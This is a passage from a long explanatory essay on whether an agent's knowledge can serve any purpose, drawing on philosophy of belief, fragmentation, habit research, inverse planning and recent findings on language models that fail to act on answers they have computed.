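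The philosopher John Campbell pointed out that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, doesn't seem to have many uses either. Wright answers that the behaviour this knowledge explains would still vary with the person's other beliefs and desires, and that this variation is what matters, not the number of uses the knowledge happens to have. For example, someone who knows how the novel ends might write about it in an exam, or keep quiet to avoid spoiling it for a friend.

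### Inference and desire

Evans's example is mainly about what an agent can do with a belief, whereas Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, looks at what an agent can infer from one. He calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help someone reach almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Ana has to make an inference of this kind before she can warn her friend. She knows from the notice that the 8:05 isn't running and from an earlier conversation that her friend was going to catch it, and she has to combine the two to conclude that her friend will be late.

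Stich distinguishes beliefs from other states that help produce them. In experiments Stich describes, Julesz showed people two identical patterns of random dots, one to each eye, and they saw no depth. When he moved part of one pattern sideways, that part seemed to stand in front of or behind the rest. Something in the visual system must have registered the difference between the two images, but the viewers couldn't report it, and Stich argues that such information is cut off from a person's beliefs. He doesn't claim that people draw every inference open to them, and he allows that some may be psychologically impossible.

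In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker builds the any-purpose assumption into his definition of belief. Someone believes a thing, he proposes, when she is inclined to do what would satisfy her desires if that belief and her others were true, and this has to hold whatever her desires happen to be. Ana believes that the 8:05 isn't running if she is disposed to do what would get her what she wants in a world where it isn't running. She would take the bus if she wanted to be at work, or message her friend if she wanted to save the friend a wasted trip to the platform. In turn, he defines desire in terms of belief. Someone wants a thing when she is inclined to do what would bring it about if her beliefs were true, whatever those beliefs happen to be.

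The philosopher Kim Sterelny takes an evolutionary approach to the subject in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). Some animals have internal states that register a feature of the environment and trigger one particular response. Others can track a feature without being committed to any particular response, and Sterelny calls the states that do this decoupled representations. Cases in between are also possible, where an animal can use a piece of information in several ways but not in every way that would help it.

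These cases in between are awkward for Evans. If a belief must by definition be available for any purpose, an animal that can use some information in only three ways doesn't have a belief, even though it can use information in more ways than the rat can. The definition also doesn't help Ben much, because he would still have to find out whether Ana has a belief or something narrower. A single action rarely shows this, since the rat and the person may both leave the food alone. When Ben sees Ana use information for one purpose and expects her to use it for another, he is assuming that she can use it for both, which may be false.

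### Separate lists of goals and facts

The assumption saves observers a lot of work. Suppose Ben has in mind ten goals that Ana might have, and ten facts, each of which she may or may not know. The facts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states of knowledge, so a table like the one for Ana's morning would need 10,240 entries to cover all ten goals. If Ana can use her knowledge for any purpose, Ben can keep one list of ten goals and another of ten facts, and work out any entry when he needs it.

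Expected utility already depends on this division, since the probabilities come from what Ana knows and the utilities from what she wants. If her goal changes from being at work by nine to meeting her friend, Ben changes only the utilities.

Ben therefore doesn't need a new account of what Ana knows when she has a new goal. Suppose she decides to ask the railway for a partial refund. Ben has never seen her do this, but he can predict that she will mention the 8:05, because its cancellation is already on his list of what she knows. Similarly, if he learns that she has heard about a strike tomorrow, he can revise what he expects her to do about work, the café and her friend all at once.

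Evans gave a similar example, a very simple language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make a hundred sentences. One could give their meanings with a hundred rules, one for each sentence, or with twenty-one: one for each name, one for each predicate and one for combining them. Both sets give every sentence the same meaning, so Evans asked what evidence would show that speakers' abilities were organised in the second way. If they were, speakers should be able to understand new sentences made from words they have already met. And when a speaker loses the ability to understand one sentence, through illness or forgetting, she should tend to lose it for other sentences with the same words.

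Ben could look for similar evidence about Ana. If a single piece of knowledge about the train serves all her goals, she should stop using it for all of them once she forgets it. If she instead remembers the cancellation when she sets off for work but not when she arranges to meet her friend, her knowledge is fragmented, and Ben needs a separate entry for each purpose.

### What competence at many goals reveals

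Ben starts with Ana's goals and knowledge and works out her action. An observer can also start with an agent's goals and actions and work out facts about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at a sufficiently varied set of goals, an observer can recover an approximate model of its environment from its choices alone.

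The model consists of transition probabilities, which are the chances that each action will lead from one state of the environment to another. The agent is a policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities don't change over time. The agent sees the whole state of its environment and doesn't choose at random.

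A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a faulty machine, which takes many steps, or find an engineer and alert them. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could achieve, where δ is its failure rate. If δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 80% as often as the best possible agent.

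The proof relies on how a competent agent chooses between two incompatible options. Suppose a lever releases a pellet 70% of the time, but the observer doesn't know this figure. He gives the agent the goal of getting either at most r pellets or more than r from ten presses, and the agent's first action commits it to one of these options. When r is 6, the probability of getting more than 6 pellets is 65%, so a perfect agent chooses that option. When r is 7, the probability of getting more than 7 is 38%, so it chooses "at most 7" instead. If the observer raises r one step at a time and sees the agent switch at 7, he can conclude that the lever works between about 65% and 74% of the time. With more presses, he can narrow this range.

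An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues show that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.2, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.25 at a depth of 11, 0.08 at 101 and 0.025 at 1,001. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.07 at a depth of 1,001. The estimates are much less useful for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error at a depth of 101 could be five times that probability for the agent with a failure rate of 0.2, so the agent may have learned nothing about the event.

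The result doesn't hold for agents that only pursue goals they can achieve in the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from such an agent, even if it always chooses perfectly. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

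Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn if it could see only part of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such environments and to agents that choose at random. The result for random choices requires a failure rate below one half and gives less accurate estimates. The paper also shows that competence at a smaller range of goals is enough.

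The recovered model describes the actual environment, which the agent may picture differently. To recover the agent's own view, including its mistakes, an observer has to assume that the agent acts competently given that view. Richens and colleagues stress that they have proved only that the agent's policy contains a world model. They haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what it knows.

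This limits how far the theorem supports the any-purpose assumption. An observer who has recovered an accurate model could in principle use it to plan for any well-defined goal, but the agent itself may not be able to. An experimenter who sees which food Evans's rat avoids could use that information to poison someone, although the rat couldn't. The proof also assumes that the agent is competent at many goals, so an observer who has seen an agent achieve only one goal can't use the theorem to predict that it will achieve another.

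## When knowledge serves some purposes and not others

People, too, have some information that they can use for one purpose and not for another, though Evans thought a person's belief, unlike his rat's aversion to a food, could serve any of her projects. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, show this limit with a puzzle: is there an English word that ends in "mt"?

The answer is "dreamt". Most readers who get stuck already knew that this is an English word and how to spell it. Elga and Rayo ask why the puzzle isn't trivial for someone who has all the information needed to solve it. They answer that this person can use the information to spell the word but not to find it from its last two letters.

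A printed telephone directory has the same limitation. Someone who has a name can find the number quickly, but someone who has only the number must search page by page for the name. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized "reverse" directories, which had the same listings in order of number.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo describe an agent with an access table, which lists the information she can use immediately in each situation or for each purpose. In mathematical terms, the table is a function from purposes to batches of information. Here is a small one for a person who is stuck on the puzzle and wants to get things right, with a column for the predicted action:

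| What she is doing | What she can use at once | What she will do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing about last night's sleep | "dreamt" is a word, spelt d-r-e-a-m-t | spells it correctly |
| Answering "Is 'dreamt' an English word ending in 'mt'?" | the same | says yes |
| Answering "Is there an English word ending in 'mt'?" | nothing relevant | says she can't think of one |

To predict her action, an observer finds the row for her situation and works out what would satisfy her desires given the information in that row. She wants to answer correctly in both the second and third rows. An observer who used a single list of what she knows would have to predict success on both questions or failure on both, and would be wrong about one.

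*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) puts probabilities in the table by giving each situation c its own probability function, P_c. The agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility according to P_c. Suppose Ana wants to be at work by nine and has read the notice about the 8:05. At breakfast, with the notice in front of her, she gives the train a 2% chance of running. At her front door, with her mind on a meeting, she acts as if the chance were 98%. On the earlier figures, the bus is worth 8 to her either way, while going to the station is worth −0.8 at breakfast and 8.8 at the door. With a choice sharpness of 0.5, she has a 97% chance of taking the bus if she decides at breakfast and a 59% chance of walking to the station if she decides at the door. She hasn't forgotten the notice, and would mention it at once if someone asked her about the train.

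In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan tells a similar story about a friend who was watching a film when a thunderstorm cut off the power to the house. The friend decided to check email instead and went upstairs to switch on the computer. Egan distinguishes this from ignorance because the friend knew that computers need electricity and that a power cut affects the whole house, but didn't use this knowledge when deciding what to do next.

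Access to knowledge can also depend on how the agent has to respond. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder that impairs visual recognition. She could not say at what angle a slot was cut, or hold up a card at the same angle, but when asked to put the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached out. Cyclists have a milder version of this problem. To turn right, a cyclist usually begins by steering left. Competent cyclists all do this, but most describe the opposite when they explain how to turn. An observer who relied on that explanation would predict the cyclist's first movement wrongly.

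### Inconsistent beliefs about a street

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Egan imagines how someone who held them might behave. If someone asks him which way is north while he is walking along Nassau Street, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the track. When he wants to get from the street to the railway, he sets off at right angles to the street, as he should if the two are parallel.

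Lewis explained this by saying that his beliefs had been split into overlapping fragments. One contained the direction of the street and the other the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Different fragments guided him in different situations, and he did not use all three beliefs together. When he eventually did, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

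Saying that Lewis was confused doesn't tell us which of his beliefs guided which tasks. Elga and Rayo illustrate the problem with a witness to a crime. She confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but when she works with a police artist, she just as confidently produces a sketch of a fat, beardless face. If she were merely unsure about the beard, she would hesitate. Saying that she believes both that the man had a beard and that he didn't would describe equally well a second witness, who picks out beardless men and helps to draw bearded ones. An access table distinguishes the two witnesses because it assigns each belief to a task.

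### Norby's objection

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby uses a version of Lewis's case to argue that fragments explain nothing. A man called Magellan believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west, and that they are parallel. His directions sometimes fit the first two beliefs and sometimes the third. Supporters of fragmentation say that Magellan acts on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. But Norby can find no account of what makes a fragment active except that it guides behaviour. Their explanation then amounts to saying that Magellan acts as if the streets are parallel when he is disposed to act that way.

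Supporters could make the weaker claim that anyone who believes something will act on it in some circumstances. Norby replies that this is also true of states that aren't beliefs. Suppose a friend complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but you go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. In that conversation, you act as if the tooth were gold.

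Norby thinks research on memory does better. People remember something more easily if they have recalled it recently or often, or if something around them acts as a cue. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may manage it after seeing the letters "Sal". Once psychologists have worked out which cues bring back which memories, they can predict when people will use what they know, and talking about "fragments" doesn't improve those predictions.

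Elga and Rayo accept part of this. They say their tables are neutral about what goes on in the mind, and that a table with too many narrow rows would merely list things the agent does. They want rows narrow enough to capture most of her behaviour and broad enough to describe it systematically.

An observer can use this to test whether a table is useful. After seeing the witness choose from one line-up, he should be able to use the table to predict her choice from another line-up of different men. If he needs a new row for every line-up, Norby is right that the table only restates what she did. Even with a good table, Ben needs the kind of facts about cues that Norby recommends to work out which row applies to Ana as she leaves the house.

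### Information that takes work to reach

Elga and Rayo also discuss a case where the difficulty is mainly in reasoning. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds to go, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. An ideally rational agent would already know the answer, but Watson, like Stich's engineer Oscar, doesn't see every consequence of what he knows, so an observer should expect him to read the note.

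Fragmentation doesn't fully explain limits like Watson's. Its supporters usually assume that the beliefs within one fragment are consistent and include everything that follows from them. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, point out that a student who has the axioms and the rules of inference in the same fragment would then know every theorem derivable from them, however long the proof.

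A defender could say that the student's knowledge of the axioms and rules is split across several fragments. The philosopher Zeynep Soysal considers this ad hoc. A chess player doesn't stop knowing the rules or the position of the pieces while she plays, so one fragment can contain everything she needs to find a winning move, and she can still miss it.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, published in January 2026, proposes instead that the agent has the information but must process it before she can act on it. The paper starts with a simple machine that Stalnaker imagined, which receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together they contain enough information to determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on that information until somebody adds a third component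 to compare their results.

A second machine in the paper checks logical arguments. It receives two formulas and tries to turn the first into the second, one step at a time, within a fixed period. It may confirm that A implies B and that B implies C, but run out of time before it gets from A to C. Bjerring and Tang say fragmentation can't produce this pattern, because an agent with the first two facts in one fragment would automatically have the third. On this view, a system has access to information for a certain behaviour if it is disposed to make that behaviour depend on the information. Whether it can do so may depend on how much time it has.

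The paper also applies this to Lewis. If the street runs east–west and the railway is parallel to it, the railway doesn't run north–south. The fragmentation view therefore implies that Lewis believed this in one fragment and would have said so in some situation. But a person with Lewis's three beliefs might never say it. A simpler explanation is that he hadn't yet drawn the conclusion.

The processing view fits the student, the chess player and perhaps the "mt" puzzle, where the solver has to search through her vocabulary. It explains the witness less well, because slow reasoning does not account for her two incompatible pictures of the same man. Stalnaker accepted both kinds of explanation, and they lead to different predictions about Ana. If she hasn't yet put the notice together with her friend's plans, a few quiet minutes may be enough for her to realise that her friend will be late.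 If the notice comes to mind only when something reminds her of trains, those minutes may not help, but seeing a station sign would bring it to mind at once.

### The fortress and the tumour

Psychologists have measured how much a reminder helps. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a problem devised by Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. How can the doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour safely?

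Some participants had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the explosives. He divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at the same time. The doctor can similarly aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

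According to the textbook chapter *10.6 Problem-Solving by Analogy*, which combines results from this paper and a later one, about 10% of people solved the problem without help and 30% after reading the story. When the experimenters also told them to use the story, between 75% and 92% solved it. An observer who knew only that someone had read the story about the general would usually be wrong to predict that she would solve the doctor's problem.

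Poor memory doesn't explain the difference. In one experiment, Gick and Holyoak had people memorise the story along with two unrelated ones. People given the hint could still pick out the right story and use it, while the solution rate fell sharply among those without it. In another, people tried the problem, read the story and tried again, and still did much worse than people who had a hint. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the comparison and also found that the hint helped.

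The hint reminds people of the story, but it also lets them know that the story is relevant, which they had no particular reason to suspect. This new information may explain part of the improvement, but people still had to work out from the story what the doctor should do.

### Special-purpose knowledge in animals

In *How Monkeys See the World* (1990), the primatologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth describe vervet monkeys that seem much cleverer about one another than about other animals. When the researchers played the scream of a young monkey through a hidden loudspeaker, other females looked towards its mother, which suggests that they knew whose offspring it was. Vervets give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Leopards often drag their kills into trees, but when the researchers put a carcass in a tree, the monkeys did not react as if a leopard might be near.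 They also did not avoid the fresh track of a python.

One explanation is that vervets can draw conclusions from indirect evidence about one another but not about predators. However, they may never have learned that a carcass in a tree is a sign of a leopard, in which case they had no such knowledge to use. They do respond to the alarm calls of starlings, so they can use at least some indirect signs of danger. To show that vervets have this knowledge but use it only for some purposes, a researcher would need to find a purpose for which they do use it.

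In *The Evolution of Intelligence and Access to the Cognitive Unconscious* (1976), the psychologist Paul Rozin suggested how such restrictions might arise and disappear. He argued that natural selection often gives animals a very capable mechanism for a single problem. A honeybee, for example, can allow for the sun's movement when it flies to food, but this doesn't make it good at other problems. Rozin proposed that intelligence grows, in evolution and in an individual's life, as these mechanisms become available for other uses. Young children hear the difference between "bat" and "pat" and use it to understand speech long before they can use it to learn an alphabet. On this view, learning to read partly means gaining access to something the child's speech system already does.

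If Rozin is right, the assumption that knowledge can serve any purpose holds better for some animals and some pieces of knowledge than for others. His proposal is hard to test because a growing child gains new knowledge as well as greater access to what it already knew.

### When the goal changes

A more direct test uses rats. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever produces food, and later comes to dislike the food. If it combines what it knows about the lever with what it now wants, it should stop pressing, but if it presses only because pressing has been rewarded in the past, it should carry on. Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation.

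In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after eating the earned food and others ill after eating the free food. When the lever returned, the rats whose illness had followed the earned food pressed less than the others, so illness alone couldn't explain the difference. The lever produced no food during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced the food and that eating it was followed by illness.

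Adams found in 1982 that longer training could remove this ability to adjust. As *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes the result, moderately trained rats stopped pressing after the experimenters paired the food with illness, while extensively trained rats continued. The paper explains the difference by distinguishing two ways of choosing. A planning system uses a model of what leads to what, so it can respond at once when an outcome loses its value, but it needs a lot of computation. A habit system stores an average value for each action and updates it only when the action has a new result. This takes little computation, but the stored value of pressing stays high until the rat presses and gets the bad food.

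The extensively trained rat would look to an observer as if it still wanted the food. The observer could check whether it does by offering it some. If the rat refuses the food but keeps pressing the lever, its pressing is a poor guide to its goal.

Researchers have had trouble showing the same effect of long training in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009, using snacks that participants had eaten until they no longer wanted them. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit and colleagues described five experiments in which extra training failed to make people less sensitive to a change in the value of the outcome. People certainly have habits, but a few days of pressing buttons in a laboratory may not create one, and participants who know they are in an experiment may pay more attention than they would in daily life. Ben therefore can't work out from the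 number of times Ana has walked to the station how likely she is to do it without thinking.

### Do observers allow for habit?

Gershman and colleagues asked whether ordinary observers take habit into account. In their first experiment, 264 people watched an agent on a map take the shortest route from work to home, either twice or eight times. A shorter route then opened. Among those who had seen two journeys, 94% expected the agent to take the new route, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight.

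The experimenters then told them that the agent had kept to the old route, and asked why. 43% of the first group and 57% of the second mentioned habit, routine or something similar. Many observers could thus use their knowledge of habits to explain the agent's behaviour but had not used it to predict that behaviour. Like the story of the general, this knowledge was available for one purpose and not the other.

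Two further experiments support this. The experimenters told 51 people about a commuter called Bob and explained that he might miss a new shortcut if he had formed a habit. These people thought Bob was more likely to keep to his old route the more days he had been commuting, though their estimates of the probability levelled off at about one half. Another 33 people answered the same question without being told about habit, and the number of days made no reliable difference to their answers.

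Gershman and colleagues conclude that people rely too much on rational planning when they predict routes. They compare their results with a study of a virtual maze, in which most people overlooked half of the available shortcuts after walking the same route nine times. But someone who overlooks a shortcut may not know about it, and then they haven't failed to use something they knew.

Their next scenario removes this doubt. A man starting a new job hears that his office doorknob will jam if he turns it anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise. Participants therefore gave habit a lot of weight, even though the man knew which way to turn the knob. The evidence that they thought he would probably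 turn it the wrong way is weaker. The difference between 41 and the midpoint of 50 has a p-value of 0.034 in a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

Participants also considered how much time the man had. When his doorknobs at home turned anticlockwise, the average prediction was 33 if he was late for a meeting and turned the knob immediately, but 64 if he was early and hesitated first. Gershman and colleagues suggest that people may associate habit more with short movements than with journeys, or that the scenario drew attention to habit by describing the doorknobs at home. The second possibility matters for everyday prediction because nobody normally tells an observer which of an agent's habits are relevant.

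Habit also changed how people judged the man. In another version, he turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office for the day. Participants rated his blame at 69 on a scale from 0 to 100 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise, and at 48 if they turned anticlockwise. In the anticlockwise case, 32 of 41 people who had to choose an explanation said he was used to turning doorknobs that way, and only one said he wanted to trap his colleague.

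### Stating the right option and choosing it

Researchers have recently measured similar gaps in language models. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied and colleagues had Google's Gemma 2 model choose repeatedly between buttons with unknown average payouts. To do well, the model had to try unfamiliar buttons as well as return to good ones. The researchers gave it a standard rule for balancing the two and had it write out its calculations before each choice. The version with 27 billion parameters calculated correctly 87% of the time. But even then, it chose the button the rule recommended only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best button it had already tried. Further training that rewarded good choices narrowed the gap.

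Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Still, they show that an observer can't assume a model will act on a correct answer it has just written. The written calculation and the choice are separate outputs, which training may have shaped differently.

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes the information a system contains, the information it uses in deciding which conclusions to keep, and the information available when it assesses its own reasoning. Several of the findings he collects show that these can differ. Orgad and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to detect a model's errors from its internal states. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model scored 0.74 when asked whether its own answers were true. The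 model therefore contained some information about its errors that its reports did not reflect.

Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence models express in words doesn't guide their decisions about whether to answer a question, even when penalties for mistakes make it better to decline. But Kumaran and colleagues (2026) report that internal representations of confidence do drive these decisions. Asking a model how sure it is may therefore be of little help in predicting whether it will decline a question.

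Such findings bear on whether a model has beliefs at all. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose several requirements for calling a model's internal state a belief. One of them, "use", is that the state must help produce the model's behavior. A classifier that can read the truth of a sentence from a model's internal states doesn't show this, because the model may not use the information the classifier found. The requirement is weaker than Evans's, because a state could meet it by affecting only one kind of output, so the information might still serve only some purposes.

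### What to ask before assuming that knowledge will be used

Ana has the day off and has read the notice, and Ben wants to know whether she will warn the friend who is coming in on the 8:05. He could begin by asking whether she has ever used train news for anything but her own journey to work. If she regularly passes it on to others, he has good reason to expect her to warn the friend. If he has only seen her change her own route, he would be relying on the any-purpose assumption to expect a warning.

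He should then consider what will remind her of the notice at the right moment, and how much she has to work out from it. If her friend writes to say that he is leaving for the train, the message will probably remind her. Without that message, she has to connect the notice with the plans her friend told her about, perhaps days ago. Time would help, and so would a reason to look for the connection, such as wondering when to leave for the café.

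Ben also needs to ask whether she will decide anything at all. If she always leaves the house at the same time and walks the same way, she may do so today before thinking about the notice, especially if she is in a hurry. Warning her friend is not part of any routine, so she won't do it out of habit.

If Ben asks Ana whether she knows that her friend's train isn't running, she will probably say yes, much as the puzzle solver recognises "dreamt" when she hears it. But his question also gives her a reminder she may have needed. If she then warns her friend, Ben still won't know whether she would have done so without being asked.

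## How observers infer goals from actions

In most of the examples so far, Ben has known or assumed what Ana wants and worked out what she will do. When he sees her from his window walking towards the station, he has to reason from her action to her goal instead. He can use the table of Ana's morning to infer her goal only if he is certain whether she has read the cancellation notice. Otherwise, he needs probabilities.

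Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare inferring goals from actions to vision. A graphics program turns a description of a scene into an image, and the visual system works back from an image to the scene. Similarly, planning turns goals and beliefs into actions, and an observer works back from the actions to the goals and beliefs. The paper calls this inverse planning. It is harder than planning because many combinations of goals and beliefs can lead to the same action, so the observer needs some idea beforehand of which combinations are plausible.

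### Ana's walk to the station

Ben can infer Ana's goal in four steps:

1. List the goals she might have.
2. Give each goal a prior probability, based on what he knew before he saw her.
3. Work out how probable her action would be if she had that goal, using the choice formula with β.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each goal, then divide each product by the sum of all the products.

The last step is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. For a goal g and an action a,

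P(g | a) = P(a | g)·P(g) / Σ P(a | g′)·P(g′)

where the sum runs over every goal g′ on the list. A goal that Ben leaves off the list gets no probability at all, whatever Ana does.

Ana works on most weekdays, so Ben gives work a prior of 0.9 and the café a prior of 0.1. Suppose he is sure that she has read the notice. On the earlier figures, with β at 0.5, she would walk to the station with a probability of 98.5% if she wanted the café and 1.1% if she wanted to be at work. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.1 × 98.5% = 9.9% for the café and 0.9 × 1.1% = 1.0% for work. The café's share of the total is 91%, which is Ben's new probability that she wants the café. One action is enough to reverse his nine-to-one prior because someone who had read the notice and wanted to get to work would rarely walk to the station.

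Now suppose Ben allows a 20% chance that she hasn't read the notice, whatever her plans are. He has to divide the work hypothesis in two:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of walking to the station | Product | Probability after seeing her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the café | 10% | 98.5% | 9.9% | 45% |
| Wants work, does not know | 18% | 61.8% | 11.1% | 51% |
| Wants work, knows | 72% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 4% |

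The probability Ben gives to Ana going to the café falls from 91% to 45%, although he has seen the same walk and hasn't changed his mind about how often she works. The probability he gives to her not having read the notice also rises from 20% to 60%, most of it from the case in which she is on her way to work.

Ben therefore has to work out what Ana wants and what she knows together. If he later learns that she had read the notice, the probability of the café goes back up to 91%, and if he learns that she hadn't, it drops to 15%. In the earlier example, when he wrongly concluded that she had the day off, he had treated her knowledge as certain, which on these figures doubled the probability of the café.

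The result also depends on how reliably Ben thinks Ana chooses, because he can infer little about a person's goals from erratic actions. If he is sure that she knows about the cancellation but thinks her choices are nearly random, with a β of 0.1, her walk raises the probability that the café is her goal to only 23%.

To predict what Ana will do next, Ben should work out what she would do under each hypothesis and weight each prediction by that hypothesis's probability, rather than rely only on the most probable hypothesis. He should then think it slightly more likely than not that she will come back to the bus stop when she sees the departure board.

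### Efficient paths and detours

The choice formula assumes that agents avoid needless effort, and evidence suggests that infants expect this too. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe a 1995 study by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues. One group of infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. A second group saw the circle make the same jump with nothing in its way. The experimenters then showed both groups scenes in which the obstacle was out of the way and the circle either went straight to the object or jumped as before. The first group looked longer at the jump, as if they had expected the circle to go straight. The second group looked equally long at both.

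Baker and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model in which the circle's goal may be either just to reach the object or to reach it by a certain route. When an obstacle explains the jump, the model assigns a higher probability to the simpler goal. When nothing explains the jump, the model gives more weight to a goal that includes the route, and so gives another jump about the same probability as a straight path.

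In a 2002 study by Gergely and colleagues, 14-month-olds watched an adult light up a box by pressing it with her forehead. In one condition her hands were free, and in the other she was holding a blanket around herself. A week later, most infants who had seen her with free hands used their heads to light the box, while most of the others used their hands. The infants seem to have reasoned that if she could have used her hands, she must have wanted to use her head.

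Baker and colleagues wanted finer measurements than infants can provide, so they asked 16 adults to watch a mouse run to a piece of cheese in a simple maze. The adults had learned that the mouse usually took a fairly direct path. In one condition, it took a direct path on all four runs. In the other, its first run was the same, but on the next three it made a detour through an unmarked spot in the middle of the maze. After each run, the adults rated which of two paths the mouse would take from a new starting point, on a scale from 1 (definitely the direct one) to 7 (definitely the detour). After one run, they leaned towards the direct path in both conditions. With each detour, they became more confident that the mouse would make another.

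Bayes' rule explains why the observers changed their minds gradually. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that "get the cheese" is 100 times as probable as "get the cheese by way of that spot", and that each detour is ten times as probable under the second goal. The odds in favor of the first goal start at 100 to 1, fall to 10 to 1 after one detour, become even after two, and reach 1 to 10 after three. These figures are invented, but the observers' ratings moved in the same way.

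The experiment is weak evidence for the exact model. Baker and colleagues used a curve to convert the model's probabilities to the seven-point scale, and they fitted the curve's position and steepness to the observers' ratings. With that adjustment and only eight average ratings to match, a model whose probabilities only rose and fell with the ratings could have fitted fairly well.

Their 2009 paper tests more versions of the idea. It begins with a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand that nobody noticed, such as posting a letter. The paper therefore compares models in which goals can change along the way, models in which an agent has stops to make before its final goal, and a simple rule based on the direction of movement. People watched an agent move through animated mazes and judged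 its goal while it was moving, judged its goal afterwards, or predicted its next journey. Baker and colleagues report that inverse planning predicted these judgements well, and that people used different kinds of goal in different tasks.

All the models in that paper assume that the agent can see the whole maze, so, like simple teleology, they cannot account for Ana not knowing about the cancellation, and Ben would stay at 91%. Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues added beliefs and perception in a 2017 paper, and later researchers credit this model with explaining how observers infer mistaken beliefs.

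### Effort and the value of a goal

Ben may want to know whether Ana wants to see her friend, and how much. He can get some idea of how much from what she is willing to put up with. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call this kind of reasoning the naive utility calculus. "Naive" means that it describes ordinary people's assumption that agents choose whatever brings the greatest reward after subtracting the cost. Ana's utilities already have this form.

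Suppose Ben knows that Ana has the day off and an invitation to meet a friend at the café, and thinks the meeting is equally likely to be worth 3 or 10 to her. The walk normally subtracts 1 from that value. If she goes, the probability that the meeting is worth 10 rises only to 60%, since she would probably have gone for 3. If ice on the pavement makes the walk subtract 6 instead, her going raises the probability to 86%. If she stays at home, Ben learns more when the walk is easy. He can then be 96% sure that the meeting is worth only 3 to her, compared with 85% when there is ice.

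Ben has to know how much Ana minds the walk. If he assumes she minds it as much as he would, but she enjoys walking on ice, he will overestimate how much she wants to see her friend.

Liu and Spelke (2016) write that by the age of five, children attribute beliefs and desires to people by assuming that people plan to maximize utility. It is less clear how early this starts, but in 2017, Liu, Spelke and two colleagues reported that ten-month-old infants can infer how much an agent values a goal from the effort the agent makes to reach it.

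### Agents who make mistakes

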